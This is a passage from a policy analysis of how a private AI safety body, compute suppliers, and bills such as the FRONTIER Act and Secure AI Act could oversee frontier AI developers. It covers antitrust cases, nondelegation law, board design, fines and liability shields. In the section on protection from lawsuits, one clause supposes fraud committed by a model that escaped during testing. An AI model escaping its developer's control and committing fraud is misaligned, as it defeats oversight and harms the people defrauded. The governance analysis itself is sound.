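With a public register, suppliers would not decide who counts as a member, and the agency could rule on doubtful subsidiaries. But suppliers could still refuse members. The condition forbids them to serve non-members without obliging them to serve members, so a developer could pay its fees, pass every test and still find no cloud provider willing to rent to it. Congress could require suppliers to serve all members on equal terms, much as railroads and telephone companies have long had to serve the public. While chips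 are scarce, the agency would then have to help decide whose orders wait. A narrower rule would bar suppliers from citing safety as a reason to refuse a member, and let the member complain to the agency if one did.

### What membership costs a small developer

Large firms that help write the rules may end up with rules that favor them over startups. A startup has fewer lawyers and less money, and every month it waits for admission uses up its investors' funds. Thomas replies that this danger is smaller in AI than among small brokers. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute, so Thomas argues that compliance costs "are not a meaningful moat". He adds that startups and their investors could use the public comment period to point out a rule that favors incumbents before it takes effect.

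His reply works for the largest developers. In the invented example, fees and testing came to $150 million, or 7.5% of a $2 billion training run. But a run at the proposed membership threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million H100-hours at the speeds assumed earlier. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that run would cost $174 million, and the same fees and testing would add 86%.

Replacing the fee with Thomas's levy on compute would help the startup, which at 0.1% would pay $174,000 instead of $50 million. It would still have to find $100 million for testing, which is 58% of the cost of the run, though a smaller share of its total spending once staff and experiments are included. The safety body could pay for the tests itself. Testing a dozen models a year at $100 million each would cost $1.2 billion, and the levy in that example would have to rise from 0.1% to at least 0.6%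 of compute sales. That seems a reasonable price for keeping the market open, and developers would no longer choose and pay their own examiners.

A startup with enough money and a safe design could still fail to win approval from a body in which its competitors vote. A similar case arose in the gas industry.

### When suppliers agree among themselves

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. It twice submitted the burner to the American Gas Association, which tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. The association's members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and rival burner makers. The association withheld the seal both times, and two utilities then refused to provide gas for the burner. Radiant Burners sued, alleging that its product was safer and more efficient than some that had passed, and that competitors had influenced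 the tests.

The lower courts dismissed *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* because Radiant Burners had not shown harm to competition in the market as a whole. The Supreme Court reversed them in 1961. It held that an agreement to withhold gas, if Radiant Burners could prove one, was the kind of restraint that antitrust law forbids even when the victim is a single small business. The Court did not decide whether the tests were fair, because the case had not gone to trial.

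The gas association case closely resembles a voluntary membership condition, with the safety body in place of the association and cloud providers in place of the utilities. A developer that can't get compute is no better off than a burner maker whose customers can't get gas.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) is closer still, because Congress had given the exchange a role in regulating its own members. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the exchange, but he had private telephone lines to several member firms, which he used to get prices and trade quickly. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. It gave Silver no warning or hearing and refused to tell him why.

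The Court ruled for Silver. Without the securities laws, it said, the disconnection would have been an illegal group boycott. Those laws required exchanges to police their members, which could justify some collective refusals, but they displaced antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the regulation work. The exchange did not need secrecy to do its job. Giving Silver notice, reasons and a chance to reply would have exposed a mistaken or anticompetitive order, and the SEC had no power to review such orders at the time.

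Later decisions left groups more room to expel a member. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a store without a hearing. It kept the stricter rule for groups that have market power or control something competitors need. The three largest cloud providers, or the leading chip designers, could well be such a group if they jointly refused service.

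Suppliers would say they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in 1978 from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that judgment to Congress. Courts often accept private safety standards, and *National Society of Professional Engineers* does not forbid them, but it makes a safety motive a poor defense for an agreement to shut someone out. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulation in the AI industry, therefore treats antitrust as the main legal limit on what such bodies can do.

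The damages alone would probably discourage suppliers from trying. A successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times its loss. In the hypothetical example, the outsider lost $900 million to higher compute prices and delay, so it could claim $2.7 billion and collect the whole sum from any one participating supplier.

A statute would change the result in both cases. A supplier that refuses a customer because the law requires it to do so has not conspired with anyone. Congress could also grant express antitrust immunity to suppliers that follow the register. Agency supervision also helps. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC had the power to review them and had used it.

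The immunity should cover only refusals that the register requires. If three cloud providers agreed to refuse a developer that was still a member, or to charge all members the same price, they should face the same liability as the gas companies.

### Private bodies with public powers

Once a statute gives legal force to the safety body's decisions, the private nondelegation doctrine limits what the body may do without government approval. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two coal cases.

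Congress once let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that would bind every other producer. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it allowed businesses to regulate their competitors. Congress then passed a revised law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

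The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates how much telephone carriers should pay into a federal fund, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate. The challengers said the commission simply accepted the company's figures. The Court answered that such an arrangement is lawful as long as the recommendations can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". By that standard, an AI safety body may draft rules for its supervisor to approve.

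The law is less settled on private enforcement, which includes expelling a member. Two appeals courts have disagreed about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that polices doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found its enforcement powers unconstitutional. The authority can investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's permission, and its penalties take effect at once unless the FTC or one of its judges suspends them. The court thought review at the end of the process came too late, partly because a person already under investigation may settle to avoid something worse.

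The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law in December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC has the final say over sanctions and could make rules requiring the authority to ask permission first. The challengers also had a harder task than in most cases because they attacked the law as a whole and had to show that no application of it could be valid. The losing sides' petitions for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026.

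Texas, which joined the Fifth Circuit case, gave figures in 2024 on how often anyone used the review. SCOTUSblog reports that the authority had issued over 2,000 rulings on track safety and taken more than 375 actions over drugs since July 2022. Judges had reviewed sanctions in 13 cases, or about one in 180. Many of the rulings may have been too minor to appeal. An AI safety body with a dozen members would produce far fewer cases, so the agency could examine each one properly.

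FINRA has faced the same objection. In 2019 it accused Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In 2022 a FINRA panel barred the firm and ordered it to stop these practices and repay more than $2.3 million. FINRA then concluded that Alpine had violated that order more than 35,000 times, collecting over $4 million, and in April 2023 it began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* recounts the history.

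The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not use its fast-track process to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Otherwise, the firm might be out of business by the time the SEC found a mistake. The ruling was preliminary and limited to expulsions. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that it left FINRA's wider authority in place and did not resolve whether the government must appoint FINRA's officers. FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

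In April 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. She held that FINRA is a private entity and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. She said Alpine's claim that it had a right to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

*Alpine* matters more to an AI safety body than the victory that followed, because a membership condition would make expulsion take effect even faster than FINRA's fast track does. Every supplier would have to stop serving the expelled member as soon as the register changed. The register should therefore change only after the agency has reviewed the expulsion, to satisfy the D.C. Circuit. The agency might also have to approve the investigation that led to the expulsion to satisfy the Fifth Circuit.

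### Two objections that pull in opposite directions

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, thinks no amount of review is enough. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA enforces federal law, so the Constitution requires the president or another proper authority to appoint its officers. Morgan argues that an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would have the same defect. Howell rejected this argument in Alpine's case, but the foundation is making it again in another case, and the appeals court in Washington has not decided it.

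Who gains the power to refuse service depends partly on whether the body counts as private. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the Supreme Court asked whether the government had created the company by statute, for public purposes, and had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Thomas's board would probably remain private by that test, because the agency could veto candidates but not choose them.

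Congress could instead have the government appoint a majority of the board. The SEC appoints every member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors and is listed by Google as a model for such a body. That would answer Morgan's objection and reduce the industry's influence. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be free to dismiss the accounting board's members, and the president can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners, so the safety body would lose the independence from the White House that Thomas considers its main advantage over an ordinary agency.

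An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects to the supervision itself. It argues that the more power a private regulator has, the more the government must control it, until the regulator becomes as slow and bureaucratic as the agency it replaced. This happened in finance. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the agency's power over the exchanges to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped never to use. By 1975 Congress had made most of the exchanges' rules and penalties subject to SEC review.

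Cato would therefore have several specialized private bodies write standards and run tests, each under the agency with expertise in its field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. An agency would decide whether to fine a developer, suspend a model or exclude a firm from the market, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect.

Cato's historical point is a fair warning about rules, which an AI safety body would change constantly, but it is a weaker argument against agency review of expulsions. A body with a dozen members might never expel one, so the agency could review every case without slowing the body's ordinary work.

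### From a complaint to a cut-off

Thomas would have the body's staff try to settle most disputes, and would reserve formal hearings for the few they can't settle. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. The court rulings and Cato's advice suggest how suppliers should act at each stage.

| Stage | Who decides | What suppliers do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff send the developer the alleged breach and the evidence | Enforcement staff | Keep serving |
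| The developer fixes the problem or contests it | Staff and developer | Keep serving |
| Hearing, then appeal inside the body | Panel, then board | Keep serving |
| Full review by a fixed deadline | Supervising agency | Keep serving, unless the agency freezes training |
| The agency confirms the expulsion and changes the register | Supervising agency | Stop training; wind down public services over a set period |
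| Appeal | Federal court | Follow the register unless the court suspends the decision |

Only independent governors should vote when the body's hearing panel considers expelling a developer. The industry has a dozen developers with many shared investors, so almost any industry representative would work for a rival, supplier or shareholder of the accused developer. The accused developer should also receive the evidence against it, except for classified material, which a judge or a lawyer with security clearance could examine on its behalf.

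Whether the developer should keep its compute during the review is harder to decide. FINRA accused Alpine of collecting improper fees from customers while it appealed. In AI, 29,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so a developer could train a whole frontier model during the review. But at the $133 million a month assumed earlier, a three-month freeze would cost the developer about $400 million even if it won, and it might accept a weak charge to get its machines back.

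A short deadline reduces both problems. The agency could be allowed to freeze a training run at once if it gave written reasons, but it would have to hold a hearing within days. If it missed the date, the machines would be released automatically. Cato would have Congress write such deadlines into the law, decide in advance whether a disputed model may stay on the market with extra safeguards, and send appeals to a single designated court. Thomas would add protections for people under investigation, similar to the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, which FINRA's members do not have.

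### Who sits on the board

These procedures protect a developer from unfair expulsion, but they don't address the opposite danger, that a body the industry pays for and partly governs never punishes anyone important. Kahn collects several complaints of this kind against FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about bad brokers at major firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found that in the first year of a new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers, FINRA applied it to no firms, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

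Some of the critics have court cases to win, and FINRA does expel firms, as Alpine's history shows. But FINRA has about 3,200 members, so it can offend any one of them without much risk. An AI safety body could begin with only a handful of members, which worries even supporters. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy backs the idea only if members have no control over which companies must join and the government reviews serious sanctions before they take effect. He would also end the body's mandate after five years unless Congress renewed it.

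Thomas expects rivalry between developers to make the body enforce its rules properly. Any rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will usually want it enforced. He would also give the body a legal duty to enforce its rules and let the agency act directly if the body didn't. The argument from rivalry is weaker than it looks because Google and Amazon profit from Anthropic's success, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivalry also gives developers no reason to want a rule enforced if it burdens them all equally.

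In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare the industry's funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that a majority of public governors solves the problem, because those governors' interests can shift. They would keep all AI industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Industry would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions such as the research group RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would evaluate the models. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

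Separate funding would give the standards more credibility, but somebody has to provide the money every year. Thomas's levy would not count as separate funding, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft would pay much of it. That leaves Congress or charitable foundations, and Thomas proposed industry funding because he considers congressional budgets unstable.

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) makes similar demands of Google's FARO: a board majority that represents the public interest, a funding requirement in law, limits on staff moving between the body and its members, and published summaries of audits. Google's paper proposes keeping final audit reports confidential and letting a company address the findings before the auditor finishes the report. Confidentiality protects security details, but if the reports can lead to expulsion, outsiders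 need at least a summary to tell whether the body has treated two developers alike.

Thomas tries to get governors whom both sides trust. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate, who would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the independent governors. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The agency could veto a new governor but could not appoint one.

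On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, the double vote would let three of the industry governors block every candidate for an independent seat. If two independent governors retired, the sides would be equal at five each, and a third retirement would give industry the majority. An administration that disliked the board could also keep seats empty by vetoing one candidate after another. Congress could prevent both with a sentence in the statute keeping each governor in office until a successor takes over.

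### Cutting off a developer with hundreds of millions of users

Even a fair and independent body might hesitate to expel a firm that much of the economy depends on. This problem has arisen in accounting. In 2002 prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, then one of five big accounting firms, with obstructing justice in the Enron affair. The firm collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. In 2005 KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors let it survive with a $456 million payment and an outside monitor. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three big firms.

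There are only about as many leading AI developers as there were big accounting firms. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companies have built their own products on its models. If Microsoft and Amazon switched off OpenAI's machines, these users and companies would suffer immediately, while the benefit would be a lower chance of some future disaster. Even the Pentagon, which was angry with Anthropic, gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

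Suppliers could drop a startup with few users far more easily than a firm that trains the largest models. The threat of expulsion would therefore be least believable against those firms, which would make the membership condition weak as well as unfair to small developers.

The body needs a smaller penalty that it could realistically use, such as stopping a developer from starting new training runs while leaving its existing models available to the public. Cloud providers usually can't separate training from public services within one account, but the body could require members to keep them in separate accounts. Users would notice nothing at first, but the developer would lose its place among the leaders over the following months, which would give it a strong reason to settle.

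Thomas would leave the heaviest penalties to the agency. The body would order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use. This division also seems right for cutting off services, because elected officials would then have to answer for the disruption.

### The government's own cut-off in June 2026

The government has shown that it can take a leading developer's models offline. The Commerce Department's export controls of June 12, 2026, applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 under similar pressure from the White House.

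No supplier took part in the cut-off, and no safety body existed to recommend it. Officials acted without a published safety standard, and Thomas notes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The episode is only partial evidence that a government would cut off a large developer, because it affected two new models for less than three weeks and Anthropic kept its computing power and the rest of its business.

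The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls the use of export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It argues that a program is voluntary in name only if the administration punishes companies that decline its requests. In early August the administration reportedly completed the testing framework that Trump's June order called for, but did not publish it. Developers know that the government may restrict a model, but outsiders can't compare its decisions with any published rule.

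The best argument for Thomas's design is that a supervised body with written rules, an independent majority and a right of appeal would treat developers more fairly than the actual alternative in 2026, which was a sudden order followed by private bargaining. Critics tend to compare the design instead with an accountable agency that publishes its rules and hears both sides.

But creating the body would not remove the older power. A member in good standing could still receive an order from the Commerce Department. Google says that its FARO would add to the government's national security programs, not replace them. Thomas expects a formal regime to replace improvised action, but his plan does not limit the use of export controls against members. To assure developers of such limits, Congress would have to state when the department may restrict a model that has passed the safety body's tests,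 and give the developer a quick hearing when it does.

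## Other ways to write the rule

American cloud providers and chip makers would need a statute before they could safely act together in refusing to supply domestic developers. A Congress willing to pass that statute could instead order developers to join the safety body and fine those that didn't, without involving the suppliers.

Large American developers could not easily avoid such a fine. At $1 million a day, the total would exceed the $283 million cost of membership in the invented example after 283 days, even for a developer that owned all its chips.

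### What a supply condition adds

A supplier can stop a training run before it starts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would instead regulate developers directly, would forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model without registering with the Commerce Department. Once the law was in force, a newly covered firm would have 90 days to register, and in that time 29,000 H100s could do nine-tenths of a run of 10²⁶ operations. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $1 million for a 100-day run. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, but the run might finish before the court acted.

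Suppliers can also stop firms that have little to lose from a fine. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $174 million. A startup that spends nearly all its money on that run can't pay a large penalty afterward, but it needs a provider before it can start. A foreign developer that rents American machines also needs a provider, and it is hard to collect a fine from if it owns nothing in the United States.

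A third advantage is that cloud providers may notice a developer the government doesn't know about. But they can do that without refusing anyone service. Congress could require them to report large customers to the supervising agency and let the agency give the orders. That would preserve most of the detection benefit and give suppliers much less power, though there would be some delay between the report and the order.

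Refusal also has drawbacks that fines don't. Honest customers have to prove who they are, some business moves abroad, and suppliers get to apply a rule to their own competitors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that governments have mainly used control over compute to deny AI to adversaries and that it would be senseless to deny compute to the domestic economy. He thinks monitoring built into chips would be a government-mandated security hole and might drive AI use underground. These are good objections to surveillance inside chips, but they apply less to a membership condition, because suppliers can rely on billing records and would refuse only a few very large customers. Ball accepts narrower bargains, such as faster permits for data centers that meet strict security rules.

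Congress could regulate both developers and suppliers. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress, which ended in January 2025, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing.

### What the supplier should ask for

Even if Congress wants suppliers to refuse some developers, membership is only one possible test. Suppliers could instead ask for a certificate for a particular model, a recent audit of the developer, or compliance with a published standard.

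A certificate suits hosts and government buyers, but it can't be used to decide who may start training a new model. It also goes out of date because, as Ball points out, developers change their models' weights almost weekly. He argues for regulating the company instead of each model.

Under a published standard, no private body controls who may buy compute. A careful developer could meet the standard without joining an association run partly by its competitors. But the supplier would need someone else to check compliance.

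An audit of the whole company avoids both problems. The developer can show a recent report before it trains anything, and the supplier only has to confirm that a licensed auditor wrote it. If suppliers accept reports from any licensed auditor, a developer in dispute with one can try another. But an audit doesn't commit the developer to following common rules or accepting penalties. A supplier that asks only for a current report would also have to serve a developer whose report was terrible. If it asks for a favorable one, the auditor gains some of the power the safety body would have had.

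### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create such auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. Only the biggest developers would have to hire one. The bill measures size over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies together. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
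| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

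A developer has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A startup that spent $10 billion on AI before it had any revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier and need neither an auditor nor a verifier. A condition on its cloud provider would cover the startup. The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

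An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the first license going to one that could take on clients. Even if everything ran on schedule, that duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

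The verifier would have guaranteed access to unredacted records, systems and staff, subject to reasonable security precautions. The FINRA-style plans leave open whether access would be guaranteed. The verifier would examine models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response is enough.

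A very large developer that refused to hire a verifier or give it access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for the fine, even if an administration friendly to the developer chose not to. The bill sets no fine for receiving a bad report or failing to make the fixes the verifier recommends, though later regulations could add one.

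Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer, which would probably include a cloud provider that kept a suspended training run going. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison. The government could therefore stop a single dangerous run through its supplier without requiring developers to join a safety body.

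A first order could last up to 45 days. An order of that length would cost the developer in the invented example about $200 million in delayed sales. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The executive branch could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would give developers some of the protection they lacked in June 2026, although an administration could still claim a different reason for acting.

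### Three weeks of access for the NSA

Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, or Secure AI Act, would require less of developers. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency would receive the weights and the software needed to run them. It could offer guidance but could not block the release or require changes.

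The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, and a new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the tests. That approach could cover a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute, but a cloud provider could not use it to decide who may train a model.

A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model was available without the agency's guidance. At $133 million a month, delaying a release for the full 21-day review would cost $93 million. A developer that released at once and handed over the model the same day might pay only $2.1 million at the minimum rate before the agency finished. It might pay nothing for the first seven days, because the Attorney General would have to give notice and a week to comply. But a court could set a higher fine, and a developer that planned ahead could do its own final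 tests during the 21 days and lose no time.

A companion bill, S.5054, would require data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity and water use. A data center that can hold tens of thousands of H100s would normally need at least that much power. The disclosures would help the supervising agency find big clusters that developers own, but the law firm's summary mentions no duty to identify who uses the machines or for what.

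The companion bill would also deny AI data centers a tax break called bonus depreciation unless they met a green-building standard. The break lets a company deduct much of the cost of equipment in the first year instead of over several years. Congress could require membership in a safety body for the same break. Suppose a developer installs $10 billion of equipment, pays tax at 21% and discounts future money at 8% a year. Deducting the whole cost at once, instead of in five equal yearly parts, is worth about $290 million, slightly more than the cost of membership. This requirement would put pressure on profitable companies that own their data centers, because a condition on cloud rentals doesn't affect them. It would put much less pressure on a developer with no taxable profit.

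### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the FRONTIER Act from their broader Great American AI Act, a draft they released in June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have required any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a licensed verifier. The FRONTIER Act, released in July, covers fewer companies. It also narrows the ban on state laws to those on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing institute, praised the narrower ban and the auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

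The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it went to two House committees on July 23, and it was still pending in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Warner introduced the Secure AI Act, S.5061, in July. King & Spalding thought his bills were unlikely to pass in their current form this session but expected the issues to return in 2027.

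Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of AI legislation as still unclear, and party leaders have not settled whether a special committee should write it. The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsorship could help it in the next session, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

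### Protection from lawsuits

Ball would give developers a reason to join without taking away anything they have now. A government commission would license private overseers, which would publish safety standards and audit each developer yearly. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, such as fraud by a model that escaped during testing.

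Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company, and he thinks developers need similar protection because people can misuse general intelligence in almost any way. He also objects to letting juries with no expertise write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

The protection is worth most to a developer that expects to lose large lawsuits and could pay the judgments. If it faces a 3% chance of a $10 billion judgment, protection is worth $300 million, enough to justify the $283 million cost of membership. If it instead faces a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and has only $100 billion in assets, the expected harm is $1 billion. Protection saves it only $100 million, however, because it could never pay the rest. The incentive to join is therefore weakest for the disasters that most worry the safety body.

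Unlike the supply levers, it works just as well on owners of data centers as on renters. It might also attract developers of open-weight models, whom a purchasing rule barely affects. Ball expects courts to treat these developers harshly, because a victim can always argue that a closed model would have had better safeguards.

People harmed by misuse would bear much of the cost, since they could no longer recover damages from a certified developer. Ball suggests limiting the protection, for instance by applying it in full only to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer might get only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. This cap would make more compensation available to victims of the worst incidents, but it would also give developers less reason to join.

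The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier from lawsuits instead of the developer. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over a death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. That might persuade firms to become verifiers despite the risk, but it gives developers no reason to hire one, so the bill has to require the largest developers to do so.

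California has adopted part of Ball's structure. In early September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up a framework for registering AI auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) does not mention any protection from lawsuits in return for certification. Without that protection, developers would have much less reason to volunteer. The FRONTIER Act would stop California from requiring outside safety audits, but a purely voluntary scheme might survive because the ban covers only laws that impose new obligations on developers.

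### Several overseers or one

Ball wants the commission to license several overseers, so developers can choose among them and switch. He takes the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Competition should keep costs down and encourage better testing methods, and overseers could specialize, for example in open-weight models.

Developers may choose the most lenient overseer. To discourage this, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke an overseer's license if it ignores serious violations. All its clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore have reason to avoid an overseer whose other clients take more risks.

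This works only if developers believe the commission would revoke an overseer's license. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $100 million in testing, and losing protection from lawsuits would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer should avoid that overseer if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 10%. But if most developers have chosen the same overseer, revoking its license would expose them all to lawsuits at once. The commission might well hesitate, as prosecutors apparently did with KPMG, so a lenient overseer could become safer for its clients as more developers chose it.

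The small number of developers makes this problem worse. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the FRONTIER Act covers only "the handful of companies" at the top, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If six developers had to hire verifiers and three verifiers shared them equally, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. A single safety body with compulsory membership can't lose a member this way.

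The FRONTIER Act has several protections against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could order a second assessment to check the first. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned the developer. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence. But a developer whose verifier lost its license would lose no legal protection, so developers would have less reason to avoid lenient verifiers than under Ball's plan.

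Competition does more to limit an overseer's power. If cloud providers accepted a current report from any licensed verifier, no single verifier could put a developer out of business. A developer with a bad report could still shop for a better one, so the new verifier should receive all the old reports and the agency should know why the developer switched. The agency could also assign verifiers and pay them from the levy on compute that Thomas proposed. That would remove the developer's influence over its verifier's income, but also much of the competition that Ball wants.

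Nobody has tested competing overseers on frontier developers, so this comparison rests on reasoning about incentives. With so few developers to oversee, competition seems more likely to weaken standards than to improve them, unless the government sets a firm minimum. Competition would still be useful if suppliers had to refuse anyone without approval, because a mistaken or biased refusal by one overseer would do less damage if the developer could apply to another.

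### The designs compared

In the table, the supply levers use membership as the test, and the first row is a plain legal duty to join.

| Design | Whom it reaches | Evidence it needs | What refusal costs the firm | Who decides | Needs Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to join, with fines | Renters and owners with assets in the United States | Register of members | Fines, then a court order | Safety body, supervising agency and courts | Yes |
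| FRONTIER Act verification | Very large developers | Reports from a licensed verifier | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | Verifier reports; Commerce and attorneys general act | Yes |
| Secure AI Act | Developers releasing models with dangerous abilities | Access to the model before release | At least $100,000 a day | Federal board sets the tests; Attorney General enforces | Yes |
| Protection from lawsuits | Developers that fear large judgments | Certificate from a private overseer | Exposure to lawsuits over misuse | Overseer, licensed by a commission | No, a state can act; yes for one national rule |
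| Cloud condition | Developers that rent | Register, ownership checks and compute records | Dearer compute and delay | Safety body and agency; providers apply the rule | Yes, for domestic customers |
| Chip condition | Developers that keep buying chips; hardly Google | Register and chip ownership records | Little at first, then a growing shortage of compute | Safety body and agency; sellers apply the rule | Yes, for domestic sales |
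| Federal contract condition | Developers that want government business | Register of members | Lost federal sales, and some private sales if the clause flows down | Safety body and purchasing agencies | Probably, for full membership; no for tests of purchased models |
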